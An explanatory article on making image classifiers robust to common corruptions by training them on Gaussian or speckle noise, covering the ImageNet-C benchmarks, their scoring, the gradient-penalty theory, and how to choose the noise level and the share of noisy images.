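# Training image classifiers on Gaussian and adversarially learned noise to resist image corruptions

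## Image corruptions and how robustness to them is measured

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. Researchers mostly train and test these networks on clean photographs, but cameras also produce pictures that are grainy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. Such a degradation is a *common corruption* if a person can still recognise what is in the picture and nobody designed the degradation to fool the classifier. Networks cope with common corruptions much worse than people do. One simple remedy is to add random noise to the training images, usually Gaussian noise, whose values follow the bell curve. A more elaborate remedy is adversarial noise training, in which a second, small network learns which noise harms the classifier most.

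Most of these experiments use ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of the clean ImageNet test images correctly. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted copies of those images, and found that it labeled 39.2% correctly (*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*).

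Common corruptions are a different problem from adversarial examples, which are images with a small change that someone has computed to make one particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, treat the difference as one between an average and a worst case. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $c$ for a corruption from some set $C$. Corruption robustness is then

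$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

the share of correct answers averaged over corruptions that take no account of the classifier. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy that any change $\delta$ below a small size $b$ can produce, $\min_{\|\delta\|<b}\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$. Strictly, the average over $C$ should reflect how often each corruption occurs in the world. Nobody knows those frequencies, and they would differ between a road camera and a photo archive, so the benchmarks simply give every corruption the same weight.

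### The benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images, producing 75 corrupted versions of each image. They sorted the corruptions into four groups. The table gives the accuracy that Rusak and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-50 on each corruption, averaged over the five severities. The group means are calculated from their figures.

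| Group | Corruptions, with ResNet-50's accuracy (%) | Group mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 29.3, shot 27.0, impulse 23.8 | 26.7 |
| Blur | defocus 38.7, frosted glass 26.8, motion 38.7, zoom 36.2 | 35.1 |
| Weather | snow 32.5, frost 38.1, fog 45.8, brightness 68.0 | 46.1 |
| Digital | contrast 39.1, elastic 45.2, pixelation 44.8, JPEG 53.4 | 45.6 |

Noise is the hardest group of corruptions for this network, while extra brightness barely affects its performance. The "elastic" corruption stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture, and "JPEG" compresses the picture enough to leave visible blocks.

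Fog and contrast behave differently from the other corruptions when a network has trained on noise. The contrast corruption pulls every pixel towards the average colour of the image. According to the copy of the ImageNet-C code in yamle, a Python library whose developers adapted the code to other image sizes, a pixel keeps 40% of its distance from that average at the mildest severity and 5% at the strongest. Fog also reduces contrast, because it adds a random cloud pattern and then rescales the sum to fit the original brightness range. If the image contains full white, the rescaling reduces the original content to 40% of its contrast at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5.

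Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions, one per group, which do not count towards the score: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Researchers can choose settings or check a method on these without using the 15 test corruptions.

Two smaller benchmarks recur in this literature. CIFAR-10-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions, at lower severity, to the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies a partly different set of 15 corruptions to handwritten digits, each at a single chosen severity. The set includes shot and impulse noise but not Gaussian noise.

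### The kinds of noise

A digital colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. In the formulas below, $x$ is one such number on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (fully bright), $x'$ is its noisy version, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The variable $z$ is a random draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, made separately for each number in the image. The settings come from yamle's copy of the code for full-size images.

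| Noise | Formula | Setting at severities 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\sigma z)$ | $\sigma$ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Shot (Poisson) | $x'=\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{Poisson}(cx)/c)$ | $c$ = 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) | $x'$ = 0 or 1 with probability $p$, otherwise $x'=x$ | $p$ = 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 |
| Uniform | $x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+u)$, with $u$ anywhere in $[-a,a]$ | not in ImageNet-C |
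| Speckle | $x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\sigma x z)$ | $\sigma$ = 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 (extra corruption) |

Gaussian noise appears in photographs taken in low light. Its standard deviation $\sigma$ is the *noise level*, the one setting that anyone training on Gaussian noise has to choose. CIFAR-10-C uses much lower noise levels than ImageNet-C, from 0.04 to 0.10, so its strongest Gaussian noise is weaker than ImageNet-C's at the second severity.

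Shot noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons. The parameter $c$ can be read as the average number of photons that a fully bright pixel collects. A pixel of value $x$ then collects a Poisson-distributed number of photons with mean $cx$, and dividing by $c$ returns the result to the original scale. At severity 5, $c$ is only 3, so the image is very grainy. Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, leaves most values unchanged and sets the rest to the minimum or maximum. Uniform noise resembles Gaussian noise, but its displacements are spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$, with a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt{3}$.

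Speckle noise differs from Gaussian noise only in multiplying the random term by the pixel's own value, so it leaves dark regions nearly intact and mostly alters bright ones. At severity 3, Gaussian noise typically shifts a dark pixel at 0.1 and a bright pixel at 0.8 by the same 0.18 before clipping. That is almost twice the dark pixel's value, and the noise turns such a pixel completely black more than a quarter of the time. Speckle noise typically shifts the dark pixel by 0.035 and the bright one by 0.28.

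Shot noise lies between Gaussian and speckle noise. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{x/c}$, so it grows with the square root of brightness, while speckle noise grows in proportion to brightness and Gaussian noise stays constant. At severity 3, shot noise changes the dark pixel by about 0.09 and the bright one by about 0.26. The similarity among the three affects which of them one can fairly train on.

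### Two scores

The simpler of the two common scores is *corruption accuracy*, which is top-1 accuracy averaged over all the corruptions and severities in a benchmark. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first choice is the correct label. ResNet-50's 39.2% is a corruption accuracy.

The second score, the *mean corruption error* or mCE, adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error by the error of AlexNet, an older and weaker network, on the same corruption. If $\bar E_c(f)$ is the share of wrong answers that a network $f$ gives on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities, its corruption error is

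$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar E_c(f)}{\bar E_c(\mathrm{AlexNet})},$$

and mCE is the mean of the 15 corruption errors. It is usual to write it in per cent. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

On Gaussian noise, for example, Rusak and colleagues report accuracies of 29.3% for ResNet-50 and 11.4% for AlexNet, averaged over severities, or errors of 70.7% and 88.6%. ResNet-50's corruption error is the first error divided by the second, about 80%. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7% for ResNet-50, averaged over all 15 corruptions.

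The two scores can rank methods differently, because dividing by AlexNet's error changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet is wrong on 56.5% of brightened images, so one extra point of accuracy on them lowers the corruption error by about 1.8 points. On Gaussian noise, where AlexNet is nearly always wrong, an extra point lowers it by only about 1.1 points. A method that improves mostly on noise therefore looks slightly less impressive in mCE than in corruption accuracy.

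Neither score separates robustness from general quality, because a network that is better on clean images tends to be better on corrupted ones too. To isolate the decline caused by corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. Its accuracy starts much higher but falls slightly more. Using a larger network can also improve the score. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, reaches an mCE of 62.2% with no special training, so comparisons between training methods mean little unless they use the same network. The leaderboard in the ImageNet-C README, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, covers only ResNet-50.

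Published numbers can also differ because some tests use compressed images and others do not. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. The maintainers strongly prefer that people test on these files rather than generate the corruptions in memory, so that everyone uses identical images. The difference may be slight for many purposes, but not for fog and contrast. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinary network both ways. On contrast at severity 4, it scored 30.7% in memory and 16.2% on the compressed files. Averaged over the five severities, the gap was about nine points for contrast and seven and a half for fog. The choice can also reverse a comparison between networks. On the mildest fog, their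 noise-trained network was about two points worse than the ordinary one in memory but about a point and a half better on the files.

### Overlap between training and test

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to state clearly if they do. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. The benchmark is meant to represent unforeseen corruptions, and a network can learn to handle one corruption while remaining fragile in general.

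Mu and Gilmer showed how large the resulting error can be. While designing MNIST-C, they tested a small network trained on clean digits on 31 candidate corruptions, and its accuracy averaged 90.4%. Fine-tuning the network (continuing its training) on all 31 corruptions raised the average to 98.0%. When they instead fine-tuned on 30 and tested on the one held out, repeating this for each corruption, the average was 91.7%, so most of the gain depended on training on the test corruption. For some corruptions there was no gain at all. On images with an inverted vertical stripe, the original network scored 91.5%, a network fine-tuned on stripes scored 99.3%, and a network fine-tuned on everything except stripes scored 75.4%.

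Noise training conflicts with this rule because Gaussian noise is both the obvious choice for training and one of the 15 test corruptions. If training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the three noise corruptions to its clean level of 76.1% and left its accuracy on the other twelve unchanged, its corruption accuracy would still rise from 39.2% to about 49%. A reader who saw only that number would conclude that the network had become much more robust to corruptions in general.

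Leaving Gaussian noise out of the average does not solve the problem, because Gaussian training can also affect accuracy on the other noises, as Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 improved with Gaussian training from 27% to 59% on shot noise and from 24% to 57% on impulse noise, neither of which it had seen. The usual precaution is therefore to report accuracy separately on the 12 *non-noise corruptions*. ResNet-50 scores 42.3% on these before noise training. When a test corruption was part of the training, Rusak and colleagues also put the full ImageNet-C score in brackets, and Kireev and colleagues print it in grey.

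The other precaution is to train on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues did this, and Hendrycks (2021) also lists a speckle-trained ResNet-50 in a comparison of robustness methods. This follows the rule but perhaps does little to serve its purpose. Speckle noise, like shot noise, disturbs each pixel independently and bright pixels most, and the speckle-trained network of Rusak and colleagues improved more on shot noise than on any other corruption. The reasoning of Kireev and colleagues about Gaussian noise seems to apply equally here, so the non-noise score is safer to rely on even for a network that was never trained on a test corruption.

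Test corruptions can also influence a method through the choice of settings. A researcher who tries ten noise levels and keeps the one with the best ImageNet-C score has fitted the method to the test, if only slightly. The four extra corruptions exist partly to prevent this. Kireev and colleagues selected their settings on the 15 test corruptions, but repeated the selection on the extra ones and report that it led to the same results.

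## How training with Gaussian or speckle noise works

Noise training changes only the images that the network learns from. The architecture and loss function stay the same, and the trained network runs the same way as an ordinary one when it classifies a new image, so the method adds no computation after training.

### One training step

Rusak and colleagues train ResNet-50 by repeating this step:

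1. Draw a batch of 70 training images, with their labels.
2. Leave half of them clean.
3. Add Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$ to the other half, with a separate draw for every colour value of every image.
4. Clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Normalise all the images: subtract the ImageNet average for each colour (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divide by the standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225).
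6. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers its average over the batch.

The noisy images keep their original labels. Write $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss, $D$ for the distribution of labelled images and $\delta$ for the noise. The objective is then

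$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\tfrac12\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

Rusak and colleagues write only the noisy half of this as a formula and describe the clean half in words. They either keep $\sigma$ fixed throughout training or draw it for each image from a short list.

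The inner average over $\delta$ can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with one new random draw each time it uses an image. This makes learning slow because the network needs many more presentations of the data to average over the noise, a drawback that Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) already identified in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data*.

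The noise is added before normalisation, so $\sigma$ refers to the original scale from 0 to 1. This order matters for reproducing the results, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 added after normalisation would have a standard deviation of only about 0.11 on the original scale.

Clipping has a large effect at high noise levels. The training command that Rusak and colleagues publish with their code sets $\sigma$ to 0.5. At that level, a mid-grey value of 0.5 becomes exactly 0 or 1 about 32% of the time. Because a black value cannot get darker, it stays black half the time and brightens otherwise, so its average after clipping is about 0.20. By symmetry, a white value averages about 0.80. The noise therefore adds grain and, on average, reduces the image's brightness range to about 60% of its original width.

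### Training settings

Rusak and colleagues fine-tune a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet images, using stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, starts at 0.001, the value at which the original training ended. Once the network converges, they divide the rate by ten and continue training. They found that this reduction helped a lot, but a second one gave no further benefit. Batches of 50 and 100 images gave similar results. Training lasted 30 to 90 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set, or about 18,000 steps at the batch size they used.

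Gaussian training from random initial weights, with a learning rate of 0.1 for 120 epochs, gave worse results than fine-tuning, though the paper does not report the size of the difference. A plausible reason is that the pretrained network already has good features for clean images, and a small learning rate preserves most of them.

Training from scratch can still work. Kireev and colleagues trained an 18-layer network from random weights on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Adding noise to half the images in each batch considerably improved its accuracy on corrupted images. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 83.8%, whereas the fine-tuned ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues lost only 0.2 points. The networks and datasets differ, so this is at most weak evidence that fine-tuning protects clean accuracy.

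### The speckle version

For speckle training, step 3 multiplies the noise by the pixel's own value, and the setting $\sigma_s$ replaces $\sigma$. Rusak and colleagues took this noise from the ImageNet-C code but do not list the strength they used among their training settings. They trained the network for only 10 epochs because it converged faster than with Gaussian noise. It labels 75.8% of clean images correctly.

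Convergence may be faster simply because this kind of speckle noise is weaker. The averages and standard deviations in step 5 give a typical size (root mean square) of about 0.5 for an ImageNet colour value. Speckle noise with setting $\sigma_s$ is therefore about as strong overall as Gaussian noise with $\sigma = \sigma_s/2$. Even the strongest setting in yamle's copy of the code, 0.60, corresponds to a Gaussian $\sigma$ of only about 0.3.

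### Small noise as a penalty on the gradient

Training with random noise could plausibly help a classifier resist other corruptions too, such as mild blur or compression. The usual mathematical explanation is that noise makes the learned function flatter around each training image, so its output changes less when the input changes slightly, whatever the cause.

The argument starts from a Taylor expansion. Ignore clipping for the moment and write $L(x)=\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss on one image. For small $\delta$,

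$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i\delta_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\delta_i\delta_j\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}.$$

Now average over the noise. Each $\delta_i$ has mean zero, so the middle term vanishes. Different colour values receive independent noise, so $\delta_i\delta_j$ averages to zero unless $i=j$, when it averages to $\sigma^2$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

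Training with noise is thus roughly the same as training without noise on a loss with an extra term, which measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the image. The term is easiest to interpret for the squared error, $L=\frac12\sum_k(f_k-y_k)^2$, where $k$ runs over the network's outputs. Differentiating twice gives

$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i^2}=\sum_k\left[\left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2+(f_k-y_k)\frac{\partial^2f_k}{\partial x_i^2}\right].$$

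The squared slope is never negative, so it acts as a penalty on steepness. The product of the error $f_k-y_k$ and the curvature is more awkward, because it can take either sign and has no lower limit. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it can be dropped. Without noise, the squared error is smallest when $f(x)$ equals the average of the correct labels for input $x$. Noise moves the best function away from that average by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. The awkward product already carries a factor $\sigma^2$, so on average it is of order $\sigma^4$, and the expansion neglects terms of that size anyway. (Bishop prints the product with an extra factor of one half, which makes no difference once it is gone.) The best function under small noise is therefore the one that minimises

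$$L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

averaged over the data. Penalties on squared derivatives are known as Tikhonov regularisation, hence the title of the paper.

Bishop's argument assumes a large dataset and a network flexible enough to represent the average label at every input, but it does not require the error on each example to be small. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) gives a shorter derivation under the stronger assumption that the network fits every training label almost exactly. This makes $f_k-y_k$ close to zero, so the product containing it can be dropped.

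The simplest example is a linear function, $f(x)=w\cdot x$. Its slope is $w$ everywhere, so the penalty is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w\|^2$, the ridge penalty that keeps weights small. With squared error there are no higher-order terms, so the equivalence is exact at any noise level. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, extend this to a random feature model, a network in which only the last layer is trained. In the limit of infinitely many noisy copies of the data, Gaussian noise amounts to a weighted ridge penalty. Their result depends on a conjecture, which they support with numerical tests. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) studies deep networks with noise in the hidden layers as well as the input, and isolates a part of the expected penalty that is always positive and outweighs the rest.

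Image classifiers use cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the conclusion is similar. If $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to category $k$, the same steps lead to the penalty

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k\frac{\|\nabla_x p_k\|^2}{p_k}.$$

Bishop derives the version for separate yes-or-no outputs, which has the same form. For speckle noise, the variance at each colour value is $\sigma_s^2x_i^2$, so each squared slope in the penalty is multiplied by $x_i^2$. Small speckle noise therefore mainly reduces the network's sensitivity to changes in bright pixels and does not penalize its sensitivity to changes in black ones.

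### Why the account fails at practical noise levels

Bishop states that the noise must be small enough that the higher-order terms do not matter. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, worked out some of those terms, including a penalty on the function's second derivatives. The next terms after the gradient penalty grow with $\sigma^4$, so raising $\sigma$ from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the gradient penalty by 100 and those terms by 10,000.

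Noise that is small at each pixel can still be large over the whole image. The squared length of the noise vector is $\|\delta\|^2=\sum_i\delta_i^2$. Each of the $d$ terms averages $\sigma^2$, so the length is close to $\sigma\sqrt d$.

A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ colour values, so Gaussian noise has a Euclidean length of about 2.8 at $\sigma=0.05$ and about 5.5 at $\sigma=0.1$. Clipping hardly changes these lengths. Kireev and colleagues measured an average distance of 5.34 between clean images and their versions with CIFAR-10-C's strongest Gaussian noise ($\sigma=0.10$). An ImageNet image at the usual size has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ colour values, so noise at $\sigma=0.5$ has a length of about 194. Clipping has a much larger effect at this noise level, reducing the average length to 135 according to Rusak and colleagues.

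The penalty account holds for the linear function however long the noise is, so a large length alone does not refute it. The expansion fails if the network's behaviour over that distance is nothing like the quadratic curve extrapolated from its slope and curvature at the clean image. This is almost certainly true of ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues scaled random Gaussian noise vectors up from zero until the ordinary network misclassified the image, which happened at a median length of 39.0. Training noise with a length of 135 is about three and a half times as long, well past the point where the ordinary network's prediction has changed on most images. Clipping also breaks one of Bishop's assumptions, that the noise has mean zero, because it pushes dark values up and bright values down.

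Kireev and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by training CIFAR-10 networks with an explicit gradient penalty and no noise. They tried several penalty strengths, and several noise levels for Gaussian training, and kept the best of each. If noise training worked only by penalizing the gradient, the two methods should have performed about equally well. The gradient penalty raised corruption accuracy from 74.6% to 78.3%. Gaussian noise raised it to 80.5% when every training image was noisy, and to 85.0% when half of each batch was left clean.

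On the three noise corruptions, average accuracy calculated from the reported figures was 52.9% for the standard network, 69.6% with the gradient penalty and 84.6% with all-noisy training. The penalty therefore achieved roughly half of the improvement that all-noisy training did. On the twelve non-noise corruptions, the gradient penalty and all-noisy training both stayed within a point of the standard network's 80.1%, while half-clean batches reached 83.9%. Flattening seems to account for part of the effect of noise training, but it does not explain the full gain on noise or the gain from half-clean training on other corruptions. This comparison used CIFAR-10, where the noise levels are low and Bishop's approximation is most likely to hold. The approximation would presumably do worse at $\sigma=0.5$ on ImageNet.

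### A thin shell around each image

The length of Gaussian noise also varies little from one draw to the next. The standard deviation of the length is about $\sigma/\sqrt2$, however many pixels the image has. On a full-size image at $\sigma=0.5$, the length before clipping is 194 with a standard deviation of 0.35. Some colour values receive a lot of noise and others almost none, but these differences average out across 150,000 values, so a draw with half the usual length will never happen in practice.

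Kireev and colleagues therefore describe Gaussian training as an average over the surface of a sphere:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\|\rho\|=\sigma\sqrt d}\big[\ell(f(x+\rho),y)\big].$$

The noisy copies of an image all lie in a thin shell around it. Minimising the loss on that shell does not guarantee a low loss inside it, where milder versions of the same noise lie. Leaving half the batch clean adds the original image at the centre, but still no training images lie between the centre and the shell.

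Noisy copies of other photographs do not fill that region either. If colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.225, two unrelated full-size photographs are very roughly 120 apart, which is less than the noise's length of about 194. But random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, including the direction from one photograph to another, along which it typically moves the image by only 0.5. By Pythagoras, a noisy copy of one photograph is therefore about $\sqrt{194^2+120^2}\approx 228$ from the other photograph, outside the other's shell. The network can learn from such noisy images because each remains closer to its own original than to any unrelated picture.

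Measurements suggest that a network behaves only partly sensibly in the gap, where it has not trained, although a smooth function often does behave sensibly in such regions. When Rusak and colleagues repeated their scaling test on the network trained at $\sigma=0.5$, the median length at first failure rose from 39.0 to 74.8, still far below its training noise's length of 135. This is only a hint, because the network may also be wrong on many of the same images at 135. The loss curves of Kireev and colleagues give clearer evidence. Their CIFAR-10 network trained only on noisy images had a higher loss on weaker noise than on noise close to its training level. A pure gradient penalty could not produce that pattern, because under it the expected loss can only rise as the noise gets stronger.

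## Choosing the noise level

To choose the noise level, Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a separate ResNet-50 at each of several values of $\sigma$ and measured its accuracy on ImageNet-C. They took these values from a list of nine that they had modelled on the benchmark's noise. Accuracy peaked at about $\sigma=0.5$, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in the benchmark, where $\sigma$ ranges from 0.08 to 0.38. If the networks had gained only from training on the benchmark's noise levels, accuracy should have peaked within that range.

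Two other experiments by the same group suggest a similar value. Inception-v3, a network with a different design, reached 49.5% on ImageNet-C after training at $\sigma=0.4$ and 50.2% at 0.5, up from 41.6%. On MNIST-C, accuracy also peaked near 0.5, at 92.4%, compared with 86.9% for a network trained on clean digits. The group trained only one network at each noise level in these searches, so the position of the peak is approximate.

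### One level or several

Rusak and colleagues tested whether a network that will meet noise of many strengths needs training at many strengths. They drew $\sigma$ separately for each noisy image from the set {0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38}, the five levels of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The table compares the result with training at $\sigma$ = 0.5 alone. The noise column is calculated from their rounded figures for the three noise corruptions.

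| Training noise for ResNet-50 | Clean (%) | All 15 corruptions (%) | 3 noise corruptions (%) | 12 non-noise corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 39.2 | 27 | 42.3 |
| $\sigma=0.5$ | 75.9 | 49.4 | 58 | 47.1 |
| Five levels, 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 65 | 45.2 |

The two noise-trained networks score about the same on the full benchmark because two differences cancel. The five-level network, having trained on the exact strengths of Gaussian noise used in the test, is about seven points better on the noise corruptions. It is almost two points worse on the other corruptions, which outnumber the noise corruptions four to one.

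Rusak and colleagues tried sampling from several sets of noise levels and concluded that one well-chosen level is enough, and that sampling can even reduce accuracy on non-noise corruptions. For the five-level set, mixing levels may not be the cause, because the noise is also much weaker overall. The set's root mean square is 0.23, so it has about a fifth of the variance of noise at 0.5. One noisy image in five has a level of just 0.08, which hides little of the picture, so the network can keep using fine texture that other corruptions destroy. The comparison changes the strength of the noise and the number of levels together, so it cannot separate their effects.

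The five-level recipe is better for photographs that are mostly grainy, but $\sigma=0.5$ is probably better when the corruptions are unknown.

### Overfitting to one noise level

A network trained at a single noise level can have a higher loss on clean images than on images with noise near that level, and average scores don't show this. Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise at levels from 0 to 0.1 to 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images and plotted the average loss against the level. For a network trained only on noisy images with $\sigma=0.05$, the loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose in both directions.

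Kireev and colleagues call this *σ-overfitting*, meaning that the network has adapted to the strength of the noise as well as its type. The likely reason is that the noisy training images form a thin shell, and the network gets no training inside it.

The effect was much stronger on ImageNet-100, the 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the plot covers noise levels up to 1. Leaving half of each batch clean reduced the problem, but the loss still had a local peak near $\sigma=0.2$. It was about 1.6 times as high there as at 0.45, even though the stronger noise hides far more of the picture from a person.

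A half-clean batch contains images at two noise levels, zero and $\sigma$. The noise level of a large image is easy to measure because the noise affects 150,000 values. The network could therefore learn one set of features for clean images and another for very noisy ones, neither of which works well at the levels in between. Kireev and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the position of the peak.

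The ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues trained at 0.5 seems to have the same weak spot. In the scaling test, the median noise length at which it first failed was 74.8. That corresponds to a noise level of about 0.19, close to the peak that Kireev and colleagues found with a different network. ImageNet-C's third and fourth severities use noise levels of 0.18 and 0.26, so the weak spot falls in the middle of the benchmark's range. It probably accounts for some of the seven points by which the network trails five-level training on the noise corruptions.

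### How many of the images should be noisy

Kireev and colleagues compared the two recipes on both datasets, training an 18-layer network from scratch each time. They searched for the best $\sigma$ separately for each recipe. The calibration error in the last column is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on corrupted images, so lower is better.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
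|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, all images noisy | 92.5 | 80.5 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10, half noisy | 93.2 | 85.0 | 9.1 |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 86.6 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet-100, all images noisy | 86.4 | 46.7 | 11.7 |
| ImageNet-100, half noisy | 83.8 | 55.2 | 6.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the half-clean recipe is better on every measure. But the two networks also differ in noise level, because the search selected 0.05 for the all-noisy recipe and 0.1 for the half-clean one. The clean images may therefore help partly by allowing stronger noise. The results by severity support this, as the half-clean network leads by 1.8 points at the mildest severity and by 7.7 points at the strongest. If the clean images only restored performance on nearly clean pictures, the lead should be largest for mild corruptions.

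Among the ImageNet-100 networks trained with noise on every image, the one with the weakest noise did best, and every stronger level did worse. The search covered ten levels from $\sigma=0.001$ to 0.6. At $\sigma=0.001$, the noise is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so this network had close to standard training. The reported figures, which show almost no loss of accuracy on clean photographs and a slight loss on corrupted ones, describe this network and not the effect of stronger noise.

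Kireev and colleagues attribute even the small loss of 0.8 points at 0.001 to σ-overfitting, which seems doubtful for noise this weak. The loss could also come from chance variation between training runs. They measured that variation only for a different method on CIFAR-10, where three runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

The share of noisy training images can be well below half. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, varied the share on CIFAR-10 in nine steps from 0% to 100%, at noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and trained an 18-layer network ten times for each setting. Making just 5% of the training images noisy greatly improved accuracy on noisy test images, and the benefit levelled off at about 10%. They describe the same pattern for salt-and-pepper noise. When it replaced a fifth of the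 pixels, a network trained on clean images classified only about 25% of the noisy test images correctly, while networks trained with noise in 10% to 20% of the images reached about 91%.

This shows that a network needs few noisy examples to learn a particular noise. Whether 10% is enough for general robustness remains unclear, because Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on clean images and on the noise it had trained on. They preferred a $\sigma$ of 0.1 or 0.3 to 0.5, and clean accuracy did fall at 0.5, especially when many training images were noisy. But accuracy on noisy images was lower at 0.5 partly because they tested those networks on noise at 0.5 and the others on weaker noise.

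### Drawing the level from a continuous range

Another way to avoid a gap between clean and noisy images is to train on every noise level in between. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford and colleagues added noise to every training image and drew each image's $\sigma$ uniformly between zero and a maximum. Kireev and colleagues, who confirmed this procedure with Ford's group, regard it as a compromise between the all-noisy and half-clean recipes.

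With a maximum of 0.4, this training raised Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues obtained 49.5% with the same type of network at a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.4. It is tempting to conclude that a fixed level works much better than a range, but the experiments differed in several other ways:

- Ford and colleagues trained from random weights for 130 epochs, while Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network.
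- Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean.
- Their network was better before any noise training, with 77.2% clean accuracy against 75.9%, and 41.6% on ImageNet-C against 38.8%.
- Ford and colleagues leave Gaussian noise out of their averages. Including it changes their 42.7% to about 42.5%.

The next table breaks the results down, with all averages calculated from the published scores for each corruption.

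| Inception-v3 | Clean (%) | 3 noise corruptions (%) | 12 non-noise corruptions (%) | All 15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, ordinary | 75.9 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 38.6 |
| Ford and colleagues, $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.4 | 74.2 | 38.9 | 43.4 | 42.5 |
| Rusak and colleagues, ordinary | 77.2 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| Rusak and colleagues, $\sigma=0.4$ | 78.1 | 59.9 | 46.9 | 49.5 |

About three of the seven points separating the two noise-trained networks existed before noise training. Most of the rest comes from the noise corruptions, on which one network gained nearly 20 points and the other fewer than four. The gains on the non-noise corruptions were similar, at 4.9 and 4.0 points. The two recipes therefore differ much less in how well they transfer to other corruptions than in their overall scores.

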